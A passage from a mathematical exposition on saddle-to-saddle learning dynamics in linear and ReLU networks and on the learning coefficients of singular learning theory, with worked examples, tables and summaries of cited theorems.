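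dw/dt = (a² + b²)(s − w) = 2w(s − w).

It follows that the ratio w/(s − w) grows exponentially at rate 2s, and solving for w gives the logistic curve

w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w(0) − 1)e^(−2st)).

The mode is half learned when w/(s − w) reaches 1. For small w(0), this switching time is very nearly

ln(s/w(0)) / (2s).

The rise from 10% to 90% of s takes ln 9/s, or about 2.2/s, however small w(0) is. With w(0) = 10⁻⁶, the times are as follows:

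| Singular value s | Switching time | Duration of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 24.9 | 8.8 |

With w(0) = 10⁻¹², the switching times are 13.8, 26.9 and 52.5, but the rises take as long as before. Smaller initial weights lengthen the pauses but do not slow the drops in loss. The switching time depends much more on s than on w(0). If the mode with s = 1 starts at 10⁻⁶, the mode with s = 0.5 has to start about 500 times larger to switch at the same time.

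Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, start every mode at the same small value α and measure time in units of log(1/α). As α goes to zero, each mode's curve becomes a step from 0 to s at time 1/(2s). In these units, the three modes in the table switch at times 0.5, 1 and 2.

### One full cycle

When one network contains all three modes, each starting at 10⁻⁶, the loss starts at 0.656 and stays there while the weights are near the origin. All three modes grow exponentially from the beginning, at rates 2, 1 and 0.5. At time 6.9 the strongest mode is half learned. By then the second has grown a thousandfold, but only to 0.001, and the third is at 0.00003.

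The strongest mode then levels off, and the loss flattens near 0.156. The end-to-end matrix comes closest to the best rank-one fit at about time 9.3, at a distance of about 0.014. The second mode is still growing at the rate it had from the start, but it is too small to affect the loss for a while, and then it rises around time 13.1. The loss flattens again near 0.031, until the third mode rises around time 24.9.

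The second mode grows from the start, alongside the first. The pause near the rank-one saddle lasts from when the first mode finishes growing until the second is large enough to visibly change the loss. Gradient flow never reaches the saddle. Starting from 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁶ reduces the closest distance from 0.014 to 0.00014, and the path passes through the saddle only in the limit of vanishing initial weights.

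### How random weights line up with the modes

This example assumed that the weights were balanced and already aligned with the modes of the target. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) traces the exact solution for balanced weights to Kenji Fukumizu's 1998 work and points out that random Gaussian weights are not balanced. If the weights start small, the imbalance matters little later, because it keeps its tiny initial size while the weights grow. The alignment assumption needs a separate argument.

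Near the origin the product W₂W₁ is negligible next to the target A, so gradient flow is approximately

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀA,  dW₂/dt = AW₁ᵀ.

This is a linear system. The weights of every hidden unit grow along the k-th mode in proportion to e^(sₖt), so the strongest mode soon dominates and all the units point the same way. Li and colleagues compare this to power iteration, a standard method for finding a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

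Zhang and colleagues calculate how complete the alignment is when the strongest component reaches order one. If the initial weights are Gaussian with standard deviation ε, the other components have only reached order ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) by then. For ε = 0.001 and s₂ = s₁/2, this is about 0.03. For s₂ = 0.9s₁, it is about 0.5, and the weights are still far from rank one. If the largest singular value occurs r times, the network's rank rises by r at once. If all the singular values are equal, the only plateau is the first one.

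Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, follow the whole process from a particular random start. The inputs are whitened, the second layer starts at zero, and the columns of the first layer's weight matrix are random orthogonal vectors of length √(2ρ). For small ρ, training separates into two phases. In the first, whose duration does not depend on ρ, the singular vectors of the end-to-end matrix line up with those of the target while the loss stays at its initial value. In the second, the singular values grow, and by time q·log(1/ρ) the network has fitted the target's singular values above 1/(2q), as far as its width allows. This is the switching rule derived above, without the assumption that the weights start out aligned.

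They also let the layer widths and the number of modes go to infinity together, so that the target's singular values fill a continuous range and the staircase becomes a smooth curve. The network still learns strong modes before weak ones, but without visible plateaus in between.

### Wide networks that evolve as narrow ones

An invariant manifold is a surface in weight space that gradient flow never leaves once it is on it. Zhang and colleagues prove, in their Theorem 3, that gradient flow preserves four relations between hidden units:

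- Two units have equal weights.
- A unit has zero outgoing weights, and its incoming weights make its response zero on every input.
- Two units have proportional weights, if the response scales with the incoming weights.
- The weights of one unit are a linear combination of those of other units, if the response is linear in the incoming weights.

In each case we can remove a unit, adjust the others and keep the same function. The network then evolves as a narrower network would, and each independent relation lowers its effective width by one.

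The linear case has a short proof. Join the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i into one vector θᵢ. Gradient flow then reads

dθᵢ/dt = M(t)θᵢ,

where the matrix M(t) is built from the current error and is the same for every unit. If θ₃ = 2θ₁ − θ₂ at one moment, both sides obey the same linear equation from then on, so they remain equal.

The same equation implies that units whose weight vectors are linearly independent at the start stay independent at every finite time. With random initial weights, the rank of these vectors therefore never changes, and "passing from rank one to rank two" means that a second singular value grows from negligible to large.

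The manifold with effective width one contains the origin, the best rank-one fit and a path of gradient flow that joins them. Small random weights start slightly off this manifold but stay close to it, because the units line up while they are still tiny. Once the weights are large enough to affect the loss, the network behaves almost as if it had a single hidden unit and moves towards the best rank-one fit. In the wide network this fit is a saddle, one of the embedded critical points described earlier.

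Near the rank-one saddle, the small components of the weights again follow a linear system, but with the unlearned part of A in place of A. The strongest missing mode grows fastest, and the path leaves the saddle close to the manifold with effective width two. Zhang and colleagues present this account of repeated cycles as a heuristic argument, although the invariance of the manifolds is a theorem.

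If this account is right, plateaus depend on training starting near a manifold of low effective width, and starting near a saddle is only one way to do that. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving a linear network large low-rank weights with a small random perturbation. The loss first fell exponentially, without a plateau, and then showed plateaus and sudden drops. Small initial weights are therefore sufficient but not necessary for plateaus in a linear network with well-separated modes.

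Two-layer tanh networks lack the manifold. Because tanh is almost linear near zero, they still develop rank-one weights early in training if their initial weights are small. But tanh's output does not scale in proportion to its input, so proportional units do not stay proportional as they grow. Gradient flow is then not directed towards a saddle with one effective unit, and Zhang and colleagues expect that such networks do not generally show saddle-to-saddle learning.

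### Time scales from the data and from the initial weights

In a linear network, the modes grow on different time scales because of the data, since each mode's growth rate is its singular value. In other architectures, the separation can come from the initial weights instead. Zhang and colleagues study units whose response is quadratic in the incoming weights. One example is linear self-attention, an attention layer without the softmax function.

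The equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t), illustrates the mechanism. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still below 0.01. Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1. Quadratic growth turns a 10% lead into a hundredfold one, so one unit grows large while the others remain close to zero.

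These two mechanisms respond differently to changes in the network and the data. Adding hidden units barely changes the loss curve of a linear network, but it shortens the plateaus of linear self-attention, because with more random draws the largest initial values lie closer together. Making all the singular values equal removes every plateau after the first in a linear network, but only shortens those of linear self-attention. Zhang and colleagues confirmed all these predictions in simulations.

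A Bayesian posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, but not on the initial weights of a training run, so the timing of plateaus can match a Bayesian quantity only to the extent that the data determine that timing. Linear networks meet this condition better than attention models do.

### What the theorems cover

Much of the above is exact only for aligned weights or relies on approximations near a saddle. The strongest general theorem for deep linear networks concerns the first step.

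Jacot and colleagues fix the width of the network, draw Gaussian weights, multiply them by α and let α go to zero. The loss can be any twice differentiable convex function of the end-to-end matrix that is not minimized at the zero matrix. They also assume that its gradient there has a unique largest singular value, which for whitened squared error means s₁ > s₂. They prove that the trajectory, shifted in time to allow for the long initial pause, converges to a path along which the network has effective width one. This path leads from the origin to a rank-one critical point and is the same for every random draw, apart from a rotation of the hidden layers.

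The result holds with probability 1 for networks with two or three layers. For deeper networks, the proof gives only a probability of at least 1/2, because it does not rule out gradient flow getting stuck at the origin or at saddles connected to it.

The initial pause lengthens quickly with depth. It is of order log(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers. A network with one unit per layer and every weight equal to a shows why. Near the origin, its weights follow da/dt ≈ s·a^(L−1). For s = 1 and an initial weight of 0.01, the weight takes about 4.6 units of time to reach order one with two layers, 100 with three and 5,000 with four.

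Depth also separates the modes more sharply. When the mode with s = 1 reaches order one, the weights of a mode with s = 0.5 have grown from 0.01 to 0.1 with two layers, but only to 0.02 with three and 0.014 with four. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that the low-rank description of training holds for larger initial weights when the factorization is deeper.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that the remaining steps follow the same pattern, with gradient flow visiting critical points of effective width one, two, three and so on until it reaches a minimum. They name two obstacles to proving this. First, random initialization ensures that the weights leave the origin in a typical direction, but nothing comparable is known about the direction in which they arrive at the next saddle. They might arrive with almost no component along the directions that lead away from it. Second, in networks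 with more than two layers, the loss at the later saddles curves upward in some directions, unlike at the origin, and the flow has to escape through the directions that remain flat.

### Greedy low-rank learning

Li and colleagues describe the same path as an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning, which fits a matrix of the form UUᵀ. The algorithm starts with a single small column in U and runs gradient descent until it converges. If the result is not optimal, the algorithm adds another small column, pointing in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and runs gradient descent again on all the columns. It repeats this until the fit is optimal, raising the rank limit by one each time.

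They prove that, for any smooth convex loss with a unique fastest escape direction at zero, gradient flow from vanishing initial weights follows the first phase of this algorithm. They prove that it also follows the next phase after a later saddle if it arrives near that saddle with positive alignment. This means that, however small α is, a fixed share of the flow's remaining distance from the saddle lies along the fastest escape direction.

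The three-mode example satisfies this condition. At the closest approach to the rank-one fit, the second mode accounts for 0.011 of the total distance of 0.014, and the proportion stays the same for smaller w(0). There is no proof for general losses and random weights. Li and colleagues simulated gradient descent on a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries observed. Over 20 random starts at each scale of the initial weights, the path came closer to that of the greedy algorithm as the scale shrank.

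The greedy description also clarifies that the kind of simplicity gradient flow favors is low rank rather than a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. An earlier conjecture held that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. Li and colleagues refute it with a 4 × 4 matrix in which only some entries are known. The missing entries can be filled in to give a rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 400 or a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, and gradient flow converges to the rank-one matrix.

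### Proofs that go beyond the first saddle

Some models have proofs that cover more than one saddle. Martin and colleagues prove such a result for two layers, whitened inputs and their special initial weights. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes another, by Jiang and coauthors (2023), for gradient descent with small steps on matrix factorization. In that result, the weights pass close to the best approximation of each rank during specified time windows. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) treats diagonal linear networks rigorously, but still calls a precise description of matrix factorization "notoriously difficult".

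Nonlinear networks require stronger assumptions. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves that, as the initial weights go to zero and time speeds up accordingly, gradient flow converges to a process that jumps from saddle to saddle, with the rank increasing by one each time. The proof is difficult partly because a unit's growth depends on what happened at several earlier saddles, just as the size of the second mode in the linear example depends on growth that began at the origin.

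For a broader class of networks, the available theorems concern the first escape. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* credits Kumar and Haupt with characterizing the first saddle after the origin in homogeneous networks, where scaling all the weights by a factor scales the output by a fixed power of that factor. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows that the gradient of every layer becomes almost rank one near the saddle, and uses this to reduce the escape to two coupled scalar inequalities.

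### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) study how deep ReLU networks leave the origin in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. The loss is not differentiable there, so there is no Hessian to give an escape direction. They instead use the fact that, near the origin of a network with L layers, multiplying all the weights by a factor c multiplies the change in loss by c^L. The direction of the weight vector then changes much faster than its length, so the direction settles first and the length grows along it afterwards. The weights can settle into different escape directions, and they leave the origin fastest along the optimal one.

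Their main theorem shows that, in this optimal direction, the second singular value of the weight matrix in sufficiently deep layers is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(−1/4), where ℓ counts layers from the input. The ReLU units in those layers also act almost linearly. The early layers can have higher rank, as shown by a counterexample with a three-layer network and eight points on a circle whose targets alternate in sign. The best direction with rank one in every layer has speed 0.414, while a direction with rank two in the first layer has speed 0.5. In their runs, wider networks were more likely to find the faster direction.

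The theorem does not prove that gradient descent finds the optimal direction. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that it does in wide networks, but note that finding this direction is NP-hard in the worst case, even in shallow networks. They also conjecture that training then visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number of dimensions its input can pass through on the way to its output. A six-layer network trained on images of handwritten digits gave some support to this second conjecture, since each layer had one dominant singular value after the first escape and a second appeared towards the end of training.

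### An optimizer that misses the first saddle

The loss determines where the saddles are, but whether training visits them also depends on the algorithm. *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank* (Long, 2026) shows this for an idealized version of Muon, an optimizer used to train large language models. Muon normalizes the gradient matrix and then applies a few Newton–Schulz steps. Each step replaces every singular value x with 1.5x − 0.5x³, which leaves 1 unchanged and multiplies small values by almost 1.5. Weak directions therefore grow faster than under gradient flow, where their slow growth keeps the path near a low-rank manifold.

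Long studies a two-layer network with quadratic units and all outgoing weights fixed at 1, which is equivalent to fitting a matrix WᵀW. With no Newton–Schulz steps, the path from vanishing initial weights comes arbitrarily close to a rank-one saddle. With enough steps, it stays at least a fixed distance from that saddle and reaches a lower loss. The proof relies on several conditions:

- One hidden unit starts at scale ε and all the others at the much smaller scale ε^b, with b > 1. The normalization includes a constant proportional to ε.
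- The task matrix C, the average of y·xxᵀ over the data, is invertible. It has at least two positive eigenvalues, and its leading eigenvalues are distinct.
- The rank-one saddle is not already an optimal fit.
- A "residual-inertia" condition holds. Let r be the number of inputs, and let p be the number of hidden units or the number of positive eigenvalues of C, whichever is smaller. Every critical point of rank at most the network's width, with loss between that of the rank-one saddle and that of the origin, must leave an error matrix with more than r − p positive eigenvalues.

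Long gives an explicit number of steps that suffices under these conditions. There is no general rule for fewer steps, and the case where all units start at the same scale remains open.

One example has three inputs, three hidden units, b = 1.25 and a task matrix with eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1. K Newton–Schulz steps multiply small singular values by 1.5^K. A second direction joins the first early in training when 1.5^K times the eigenvalue ratio 2/3 exceeds b, which happens when K is at least 2. With two or three steps, the path still approaches the rank-one saddle. With four or more, all three directions take part and the path misses it. This matched simulations with 32 random draws, in which, as ε shrank, the paths came closer to the saddle for K up to 3 but not for K = 4, 5 or 6.

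All of these runs had the same loss function and therefore the same singular points. If a Bayesian learner's order depends only on the loss and the prior, then changing the optimizer can make training stop matching that order without changing the geometry.

### What minibatch noise changes

In practice, training usually estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, ask whether the resulting noise disrupts the sequence of saddles. They model training as a differential equation with a random term and assume whitened Gaussian inputs, a fresh batch at every step, and weights that remain balanced and aligned with the modes. Each mode then follows its own equation. For two layers, the variance that the noise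 adds to w per unit of time is

4(η/B)·(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w²,

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs, called label noise.

The factor w² makes the noise in an unlearned mode as small as the mode itself, so noise cannot suddenly lift a weak mode to full size. Without label noise, the variance peaks at w = s/2, in the middle of the rise, and vanishes once the network has learned the mode, so the noise is strong during the transitions and weak during the pauses.

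In simulations of a six-layer network with five modes, noisy training learned the modes in the same descending order as gradient descent, but more slowly. The evidence that noise changes the timing but not the order comes from these simulations and the separate mode equations, and is not a proof for general weights. Corlouer and colleagues found that alignment does not always hold in practice. Their continuous model is also inaccurate about timing. In one comparison, it learned all the modes in about 30 units of time, while actual stochastic gradient descent took about 200.

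Without label noise, each mode w settles at s in the long run, as under gradient flow. Label noise keeps w fluctuating around s, with an approximately Gaussian long-run distribution whose variance for two layers is about (η/B)σ²s. Corlouer and colleagues describe this as approximately a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability falls exponentially with the loss.

A Bayesian posterior has the same exponential form but a different width. For the network with unit output noise, the posterior variance of a well-determined mode is about 1/n, whatever its singular value s. The variance under stochastic gradient descent is proportional to s and depends on the learning rate and batch size instead of n. So even at the end of training, minibatch noise does not make gradient descent sample from the posterior.

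## The learning coefficient of each rank

To predict when a Bayesian learner will accept a higher rank, we need to know how the learning coefficient λ, the exponent of the low-loss volume, depends on rank. Linear networks are one of the few families of neural networks for which λ is known exactly. The results below assume that a true matrix of rank r generates the data, with Gaussian noise, and that the network is wide enough to represent this matrix.

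### The formula for two layers

Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe published the two-layer formula in 2005. The network has N inputs, H hidden units and M outputs, and r is at most the smallest of these. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, give the result in a compact form, with the multiplicity m:

| Condition | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| H + r > M + N | MN/2 | 1 |
| M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
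| N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| none of these, M + N + H + r even | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| none of these, M + N + H + r odd | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |

The first row covers very wide hidden layers. The next two cover networks with many more outputs than inputs, or the reverse. The last two cover layers of comparable width.

MN/2 is the learning coefficient of ordinary linear regression, where each of the MN matrix entries is a free parameter and adds 1/2. λ never exceeds this value. In the last two rows, λ is lower than MN/2 by an amount that depends on M + N − H − r. The hidden width H and the true rank r enter only through their sum, so adding a hidden unit raises λ by as much as increasing the true rank by one.

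For 4 × 4 matrices the formula gives these values, with m = 1 except where marked:

| True rank | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 6 | H = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 (m = 2) | 7 (m = 2) | 8 (m = 2) | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | – | 8 (m = 2) | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | – | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With four hidden units, the first mode adds 1 to λ, the second and third add 1/2 each, and the fourth adds nothing. In general, while the layers stay comparable in width, going from rank r to rank r + 1 adds ⌊g/2⌋/2 to λ, where g = M + N − H − r. The increase is never negative, and it is zero when g is 1 or less.

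If the hidden width H is at least M + N, every rank has λ = MN/2, so the λ log n term of the free energy is the same for a zero matrix as for a full-rank one. But the plateaus of gradient flow hardly depend on H.

Rectangular matrices can behave differently. With 5 outputs, 3 inputs and 3 hidden units, λ is 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 for ranks 0 to 3, so each additional mode raises λ by 1. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) uses a model with the same numbers of outputs and inputs to illustrate a difficulty in choosing a rank from data. Because λ depends on the true matrix as well as the network, the complexity penalty depends on the true rank, which is the quantity statisticians are trying to find.

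### Used and unused rank

We can derive the formula by counting the conditions that the weights must satisfy. We choose coordinates in which the true matrix is diagonal, with its r nonzero entries first. The error W₂W₁ − A then has two parts: the entries in the first r rows or the first r columns, and the remaining block of size (M − r) × (N − r).

The first part has r(M + N − r) entries. Small changes to the weights can move each of them independently at first order, so we can use these entries as coordinates. Each one appears squared in the loss and adds 1/2 to λ, as in a regular model.

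For the remaining block, we can use the row and column operations of Gaussian elimination to remove the influence of the first part. What is left is a product BC, where B has size (M − r) × (H − r) and C has size (H − r) × (N − r). This is a smaller linear network with r fewer units in every layer, and its target is the zero matrix. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the rule that combines the two parts: when two nonnegative functions depend on separate variables, the λ of their sum is the sum of their λ's. Therefore

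λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + the coefficient of the unused network.

In the unused part of the network, the product BC must be zero. If B has rank a, its entries satisfy (M − r − a)(H − r − a) independent conditions. The columns of C must lie in the null space of B, which adds a(N − r) more. The set of weights with BC = 0 has its largest dimension at the value of a that minimizes the total number of conditions.

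For a 4 × 4 zero matrix and four hidden units, the totals for a = 0 to 4 are 16, 13, 12, 13 and 16. The minimum is 12 conditions, reached when each matrix loses half of its rank. Setting W₂ = 0 and leaving W₁ unrestricted takes 16. Each condition adds 1/2 to λ, so λ = 12/2 = 6.

For a true matrix of rank one, the used part adds 7/2. The unused network is 3 × 3 with three hidden units, and its totals are 9, 7, 7 and 9. Half the minimum adds another 7/2, which gives λ = 7. The minimum occurs at two values of a, so the set of perfect fits has two largest pieces. These pieces cross, which produces the extra logarithm that makes m = 2, as the crossing axes did for the loss (ab)². Such ties occur exactly when M + N + H + r is odd, which explains the last row of the formula.

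The count also explains why λ stops depending on rank in wide networks. When H + r exceeds M + N, the number of conditions is smallest when B has full rank M − r, and C must then satisfy (M − r)(N − r) conditions. Adding the r(M + N − r) conditions from the used part gives MN for every r.

Near a smooth set of perfect fits defined by c conditions, all weights within a distance of order √ε have loss below ε, and they fill a volume of order ε^(c/2). This shows only that λ is at most c/2, and λ could be smaller if the loss is flatter than quadratic. For example, the loss u⁴ has a single minimum at u = 0, defined by one condition, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. The argument therefore relies on a result of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, who compared their count with Aoyagi's formula and found that λ is exactly half the codimension for linear networks of every depth. They describe these networks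 as "mildly singular".

### Deeper networks

Aoyagi later extended the result to any number of layers. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates it as follows:

Subtract r from the width of every layer, including the input and the output. If one of these reduced widths is zero, λ = r(M + N − r)/2 and m = 1. Otherwise, keep the ℓ + 1 smallest reduced widths, with ℓ chosen so that their sum S is at least ℓ times every width kept and less than ℓ times every width dropped. Let Q be the sum of the squares of the kept widths. Let a be the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, with a = ℓ if the division is exact. Then

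λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + (S² + a(ℓ − a))/(4ℓ) − Q/4,

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The formula does not depend on the widths of very wide layers, which generalizes the saturation at H = 8. If every layer has a bias vector, λ rises by M/2 at every rank, because the biases together add one free offset to each output.

With every layer of width 4, the values of λ are as follows, with m in brackets:

| True rank | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
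|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (1) | 5.5 (3) | 5 (1) |
| 1 | 7 (2) | 6.5 (1) | 6.5 (4) |
| 2 | 7.5 (1) | 7.5 (3) | 7.5 (5) |
| 3 | 8 (2) | 8 (3) | 8 (4) |
| 4 | 8 (1) | 8 (1) | 8 (1) |

Depth makes low rank cheaper but leaves full rank at 8. The reason is visible in a minimization problem that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi derive. Suppose all layers have width d and the product must be zero. Each of the d input directions then has to disappear at some layer. If eᵢ of them disappear at layer i, the weights satisfy

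(d² + e₁² + e₂² + …)/2

conditions. For a fixed total d, the sum of squares is smallest when the losses are spread evenly. With d = 4, two layers lose two directions each, for (16 + 8)/2 = 12 conditions. Three layers lose 2, 1 and 1, for 11 conditions, and four layers lose one each, for 10. Further layers have nothing left to share, so λ for the zero matrix stays at 5 however deep the network is. A full-rank target leaves no direction to lose, so depth cannot help.

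Lau and colleagues evaluated Aoyagi's formula for random architectures with 2 to 800 hidden layers and widths from 100 to 2,000. λ decreased with depth, even though the deeper networks had more weights.

Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi's version of the formula for the multiplicity m omits the final + 1, but a chain of four single weights shows that the term is needed. When the true value is zero, the loss is (abcd)², all four variables tie, and m is 4. Aoyagi's formula gives 1·3 + 1 = 4, while the version without the last term gives 3.

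At every depth, λ stays the same or increases as the rank rises. A matrix of rank r is a limit of matrices of rank r + 1. In such a limit, the set of weights that compute the matrix can gain dimensions but cannot lose them, so computing the lower-rank matrix never imposes more conditions on the weights.

### Which weights are the most singular

Weights that compute the same function can have different local learning coefficients, and the formula gives the smallest of them. The 4 × 4 zero matrix with four hidden units shows the range:

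| Ranks of W₂ and W₁ | Rank of the derivative | Half that rank | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 and 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 and 2 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 and 3 | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 and 4 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

If W₂ is zero and W₁ is invertible, the derivative is onto and the local λ is 8, the same as for a full-rank matrix. If both weight matrices are zero, the network computes the same function, but the local λ is 6.

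The third column is a lower bound on λ. At a perfect fit with whitened inputs, the Hessian of the loss has the same rank as the derivative of the parameter-to-function map. If this rank is ρ, a change of coordinates turns the excess loss into a sum of ρ squared coordinates plus a nonnegative function of the others. The squares contribute ρ/2 to λ and the other function contributes at least zero, so λ is at least ρ/2. It is at most half the number of conditions that define the perfect fits near the point. The two bounds are equal in the bottom three rows. At the origin the lower bound is zero, so the Hessian gives no information about λ.

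Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, derives an exact value between the bounds for many smooth points of the set of perfect fits. Let c be the number of conditions. If the c − ρ directions that the Hessian misses first affect the log-likelihood at order k, then, under some independence conditions,

λ = ρ/2 + (c − ρ)/(2k).

In a mixture of two binomial distributions, for instance, the excess loss near one point behaves like θ₁² + θ₂⁴. This gives c = 2, ρ = 1 and k = 2, so λ = 3/4, whereas the bounds alone only show that λ is between 1/2 and 1. Kurumadani also applies the formula to a linear network with one input, two hidden units, two outputs and a true matrix of rank one. There the Hessian accounts for all of λ, which equals 1, in agreement with Aoyagi and Watanabe.

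In a linear network, the smallest local λ always occurs at balanced weights, where W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. At these weights, the product P = W₂W₁ satisfies PPᵀ = (W₂W₂ᵀ)², so W₂ has the same rank as P, and so does W₁. In deeper networks, balance gives every product of consecutive weight matrices the same rank r. Balanced weights therefore lie in the lowest stratum of the fibre.

Two facts then complete the argument:

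- λ is constant on each stratum. A change of basis that preserves the target can carry any point of a stratum to any other, and it changes the loss by at most a bounded factor.
- λ cannot jump up in a limit. A ball around a limit point contains smaller balls around points that approach it, so it holds at least as much low-loss volume.

No stratum has a smaller λ than the lowest one, because points of every stratum approach it. Other strata can have the same λ, as in the first three rows of the table.

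Training preserves the slight imbalance of small random initial weights, so it ends close to this most singular stratum but generally not exactly on it. The unused parts of the matrices can keep tiny nonzero values, and λ may then be larger at the exact end point than at the balanced weights nearby.

### Diagonal networks

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input xᵢ by its own coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. In the two-layer version, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and no two coefficients share a weight. A simple network here is a sparse one, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero.

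Suppose the design has full rank, meaning that the covariance matrix of the d inputs is invertible. The excess loss then lies between two constant multiples of

(u₁v₁ − β₁*)² + … + (u_d v_d − β_d*)²,

where the starred values are the true coefficients. Bounded factors do not affect λ or m, and the terms involve separate weights, so the λ's of the terms add up.

Each true coefficient gives λ = 1/2, with m = 1 if it is nonzero (the hyperbola worked out earlier) and m = 2 if it is zero (the crossing axes). *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) quotes a general theorem for sums of this kind that also gives 1/2 for each zero coefficient. So λ = d/2 for every true vector, however sparse.

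Only the multiplicity m depends on sparsity. When functions of separate variables are added, the multiplicity of the sum is the sum of their multiplicities, minus one for each addition. With z zero coefficients, m is therefore z + 1. Each zero lowers the free energy by log log n, which is about 2.6 at a million observations. Removing a parameter from a regular model would lower it by ½ log n, or about 6.9.

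Adding layers does not change λ. If each coefficient is a product of L separate weights, a zero coefficient still has λ = 1/2, but its multiplicity is L.

The same effect appears in the 4 × 4 table, where λ is 8 at both rank 3 and rank 4, while m falls from 2 to 1. This happens because the unused network at rank 3 is a single pair of weights, and a diagonal network consists entirely of such pairs. In the full matrix network, λ is lower at lower ranks because the loss of rank in the unused rows and columns can be split between the two matrices, which is impossible with a single pair.

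Gradient flow still learns a diagonal network in stages, because with whitened inputs and small balanced weights each coefficient behaves like a separate mode. The loss falls in steps even though λ is the same whether the true vector is sparse or dense.

The result changes if each coefficient is a power of a single weight, βᵢ = uᵢ^L. For a nonzero true value, the loss is quadratic around the solution and λ is still 1/2. For a true value of zero, the loss is u^(2L) and λ is 1/(2L). With k nonzero coefficients,

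λ = k/2 + (d − k)/(2L).

For d = 10, k = 2 and L = 2, the learning coefficient is 3, compared with 5 for the product form. Tying the weights lowers it because one small weight makes every factor small, so more of the prior lies near zero. With weights uniform between −1 and 1, u² is within 0.0001 of zero for 1% of the prior, compared with about 0.1% for uv.

Squares cannot produce negative coefficients, so researchers often use β = u² − v² instead. This factors as (u − v)(u + v), which becomes a product of two separate weights when the coordinates are rotated, so a zero coefficient again has λ = 1/2. With cubes instead of squares, a blow-up calculation gives λ = 1/3. Gradient flow keeps the same form when the coordinates rotate, but λ depends strongly on whether the network's weights are tied.

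### Checks against numerical estimates

For most networks nobody knows λ, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Lau and colleagues start from a minimum w* and draw weights with density proportional to exp(−tLₙ(w)), where t = n/log n, multiplied by a Gaussian factor that keeps the samples close to w*. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows like ε^λ, the average excess loss of these samples is approximately λ/t, so multiplying the measured average by t gives an estimate of λ. The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to minibatch gradient steps.

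They tested the estimator on 545 random deep linear networks in six size classes, with about 1,000 to 100 million weights. The largest class had 2 to 40 hidden layers with widths between 500 and 3,000. Each weight matrix had a 50% chance of being reduced to a random rank, and the resulting network generated the data. The estimates agreed well with Aoyagi's values at the weights that generated the data and at minima that stochastic gradient descent found.

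Lau and colleagues acknowledge that Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all perfect fits, while their tests measured the local λ at one random fit. They did not expect the two values to differ much, but they can differ even in a two-layer network. If W₂ is an invertible 4 × 4 matrix and W₁ has rank 2, the local λ is 8, while the formula gives 7.5 for a true matrix of rank 2. For low-rank targets in deep networks of equal width, the local λ can be nearly twice the smallest. The tests also varied width, depth and rank together, so they support the overall scale of the formula more directly than the small differences between neighbouring ranks.

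Two smaller checks use networks whose hidden width equals the true rank. Liu and Suzuki used a network with 3 inputs, 4 outputs, 3 hidden units and rank 3. Their estimate was 6.329, about 5% above the exact value of 6. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs at 20 hidden widths between 1 and 100. The formula gives r(200 − r)/2, or 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve had the terms 87.342r − 0.429r², which have the right shape but coefficients about 13% to 14% too small.

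When the width equals the rank, no part of the network is unused, and λ is half the dimension of the set of rank-r matrices. These two checks therefore test only the used part of the formula. Support for the reduction in λ due to unused rank comes from the proofs and from the tests by Lau and colleagues.

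## Why a saddle has no ordinary learning coefficient

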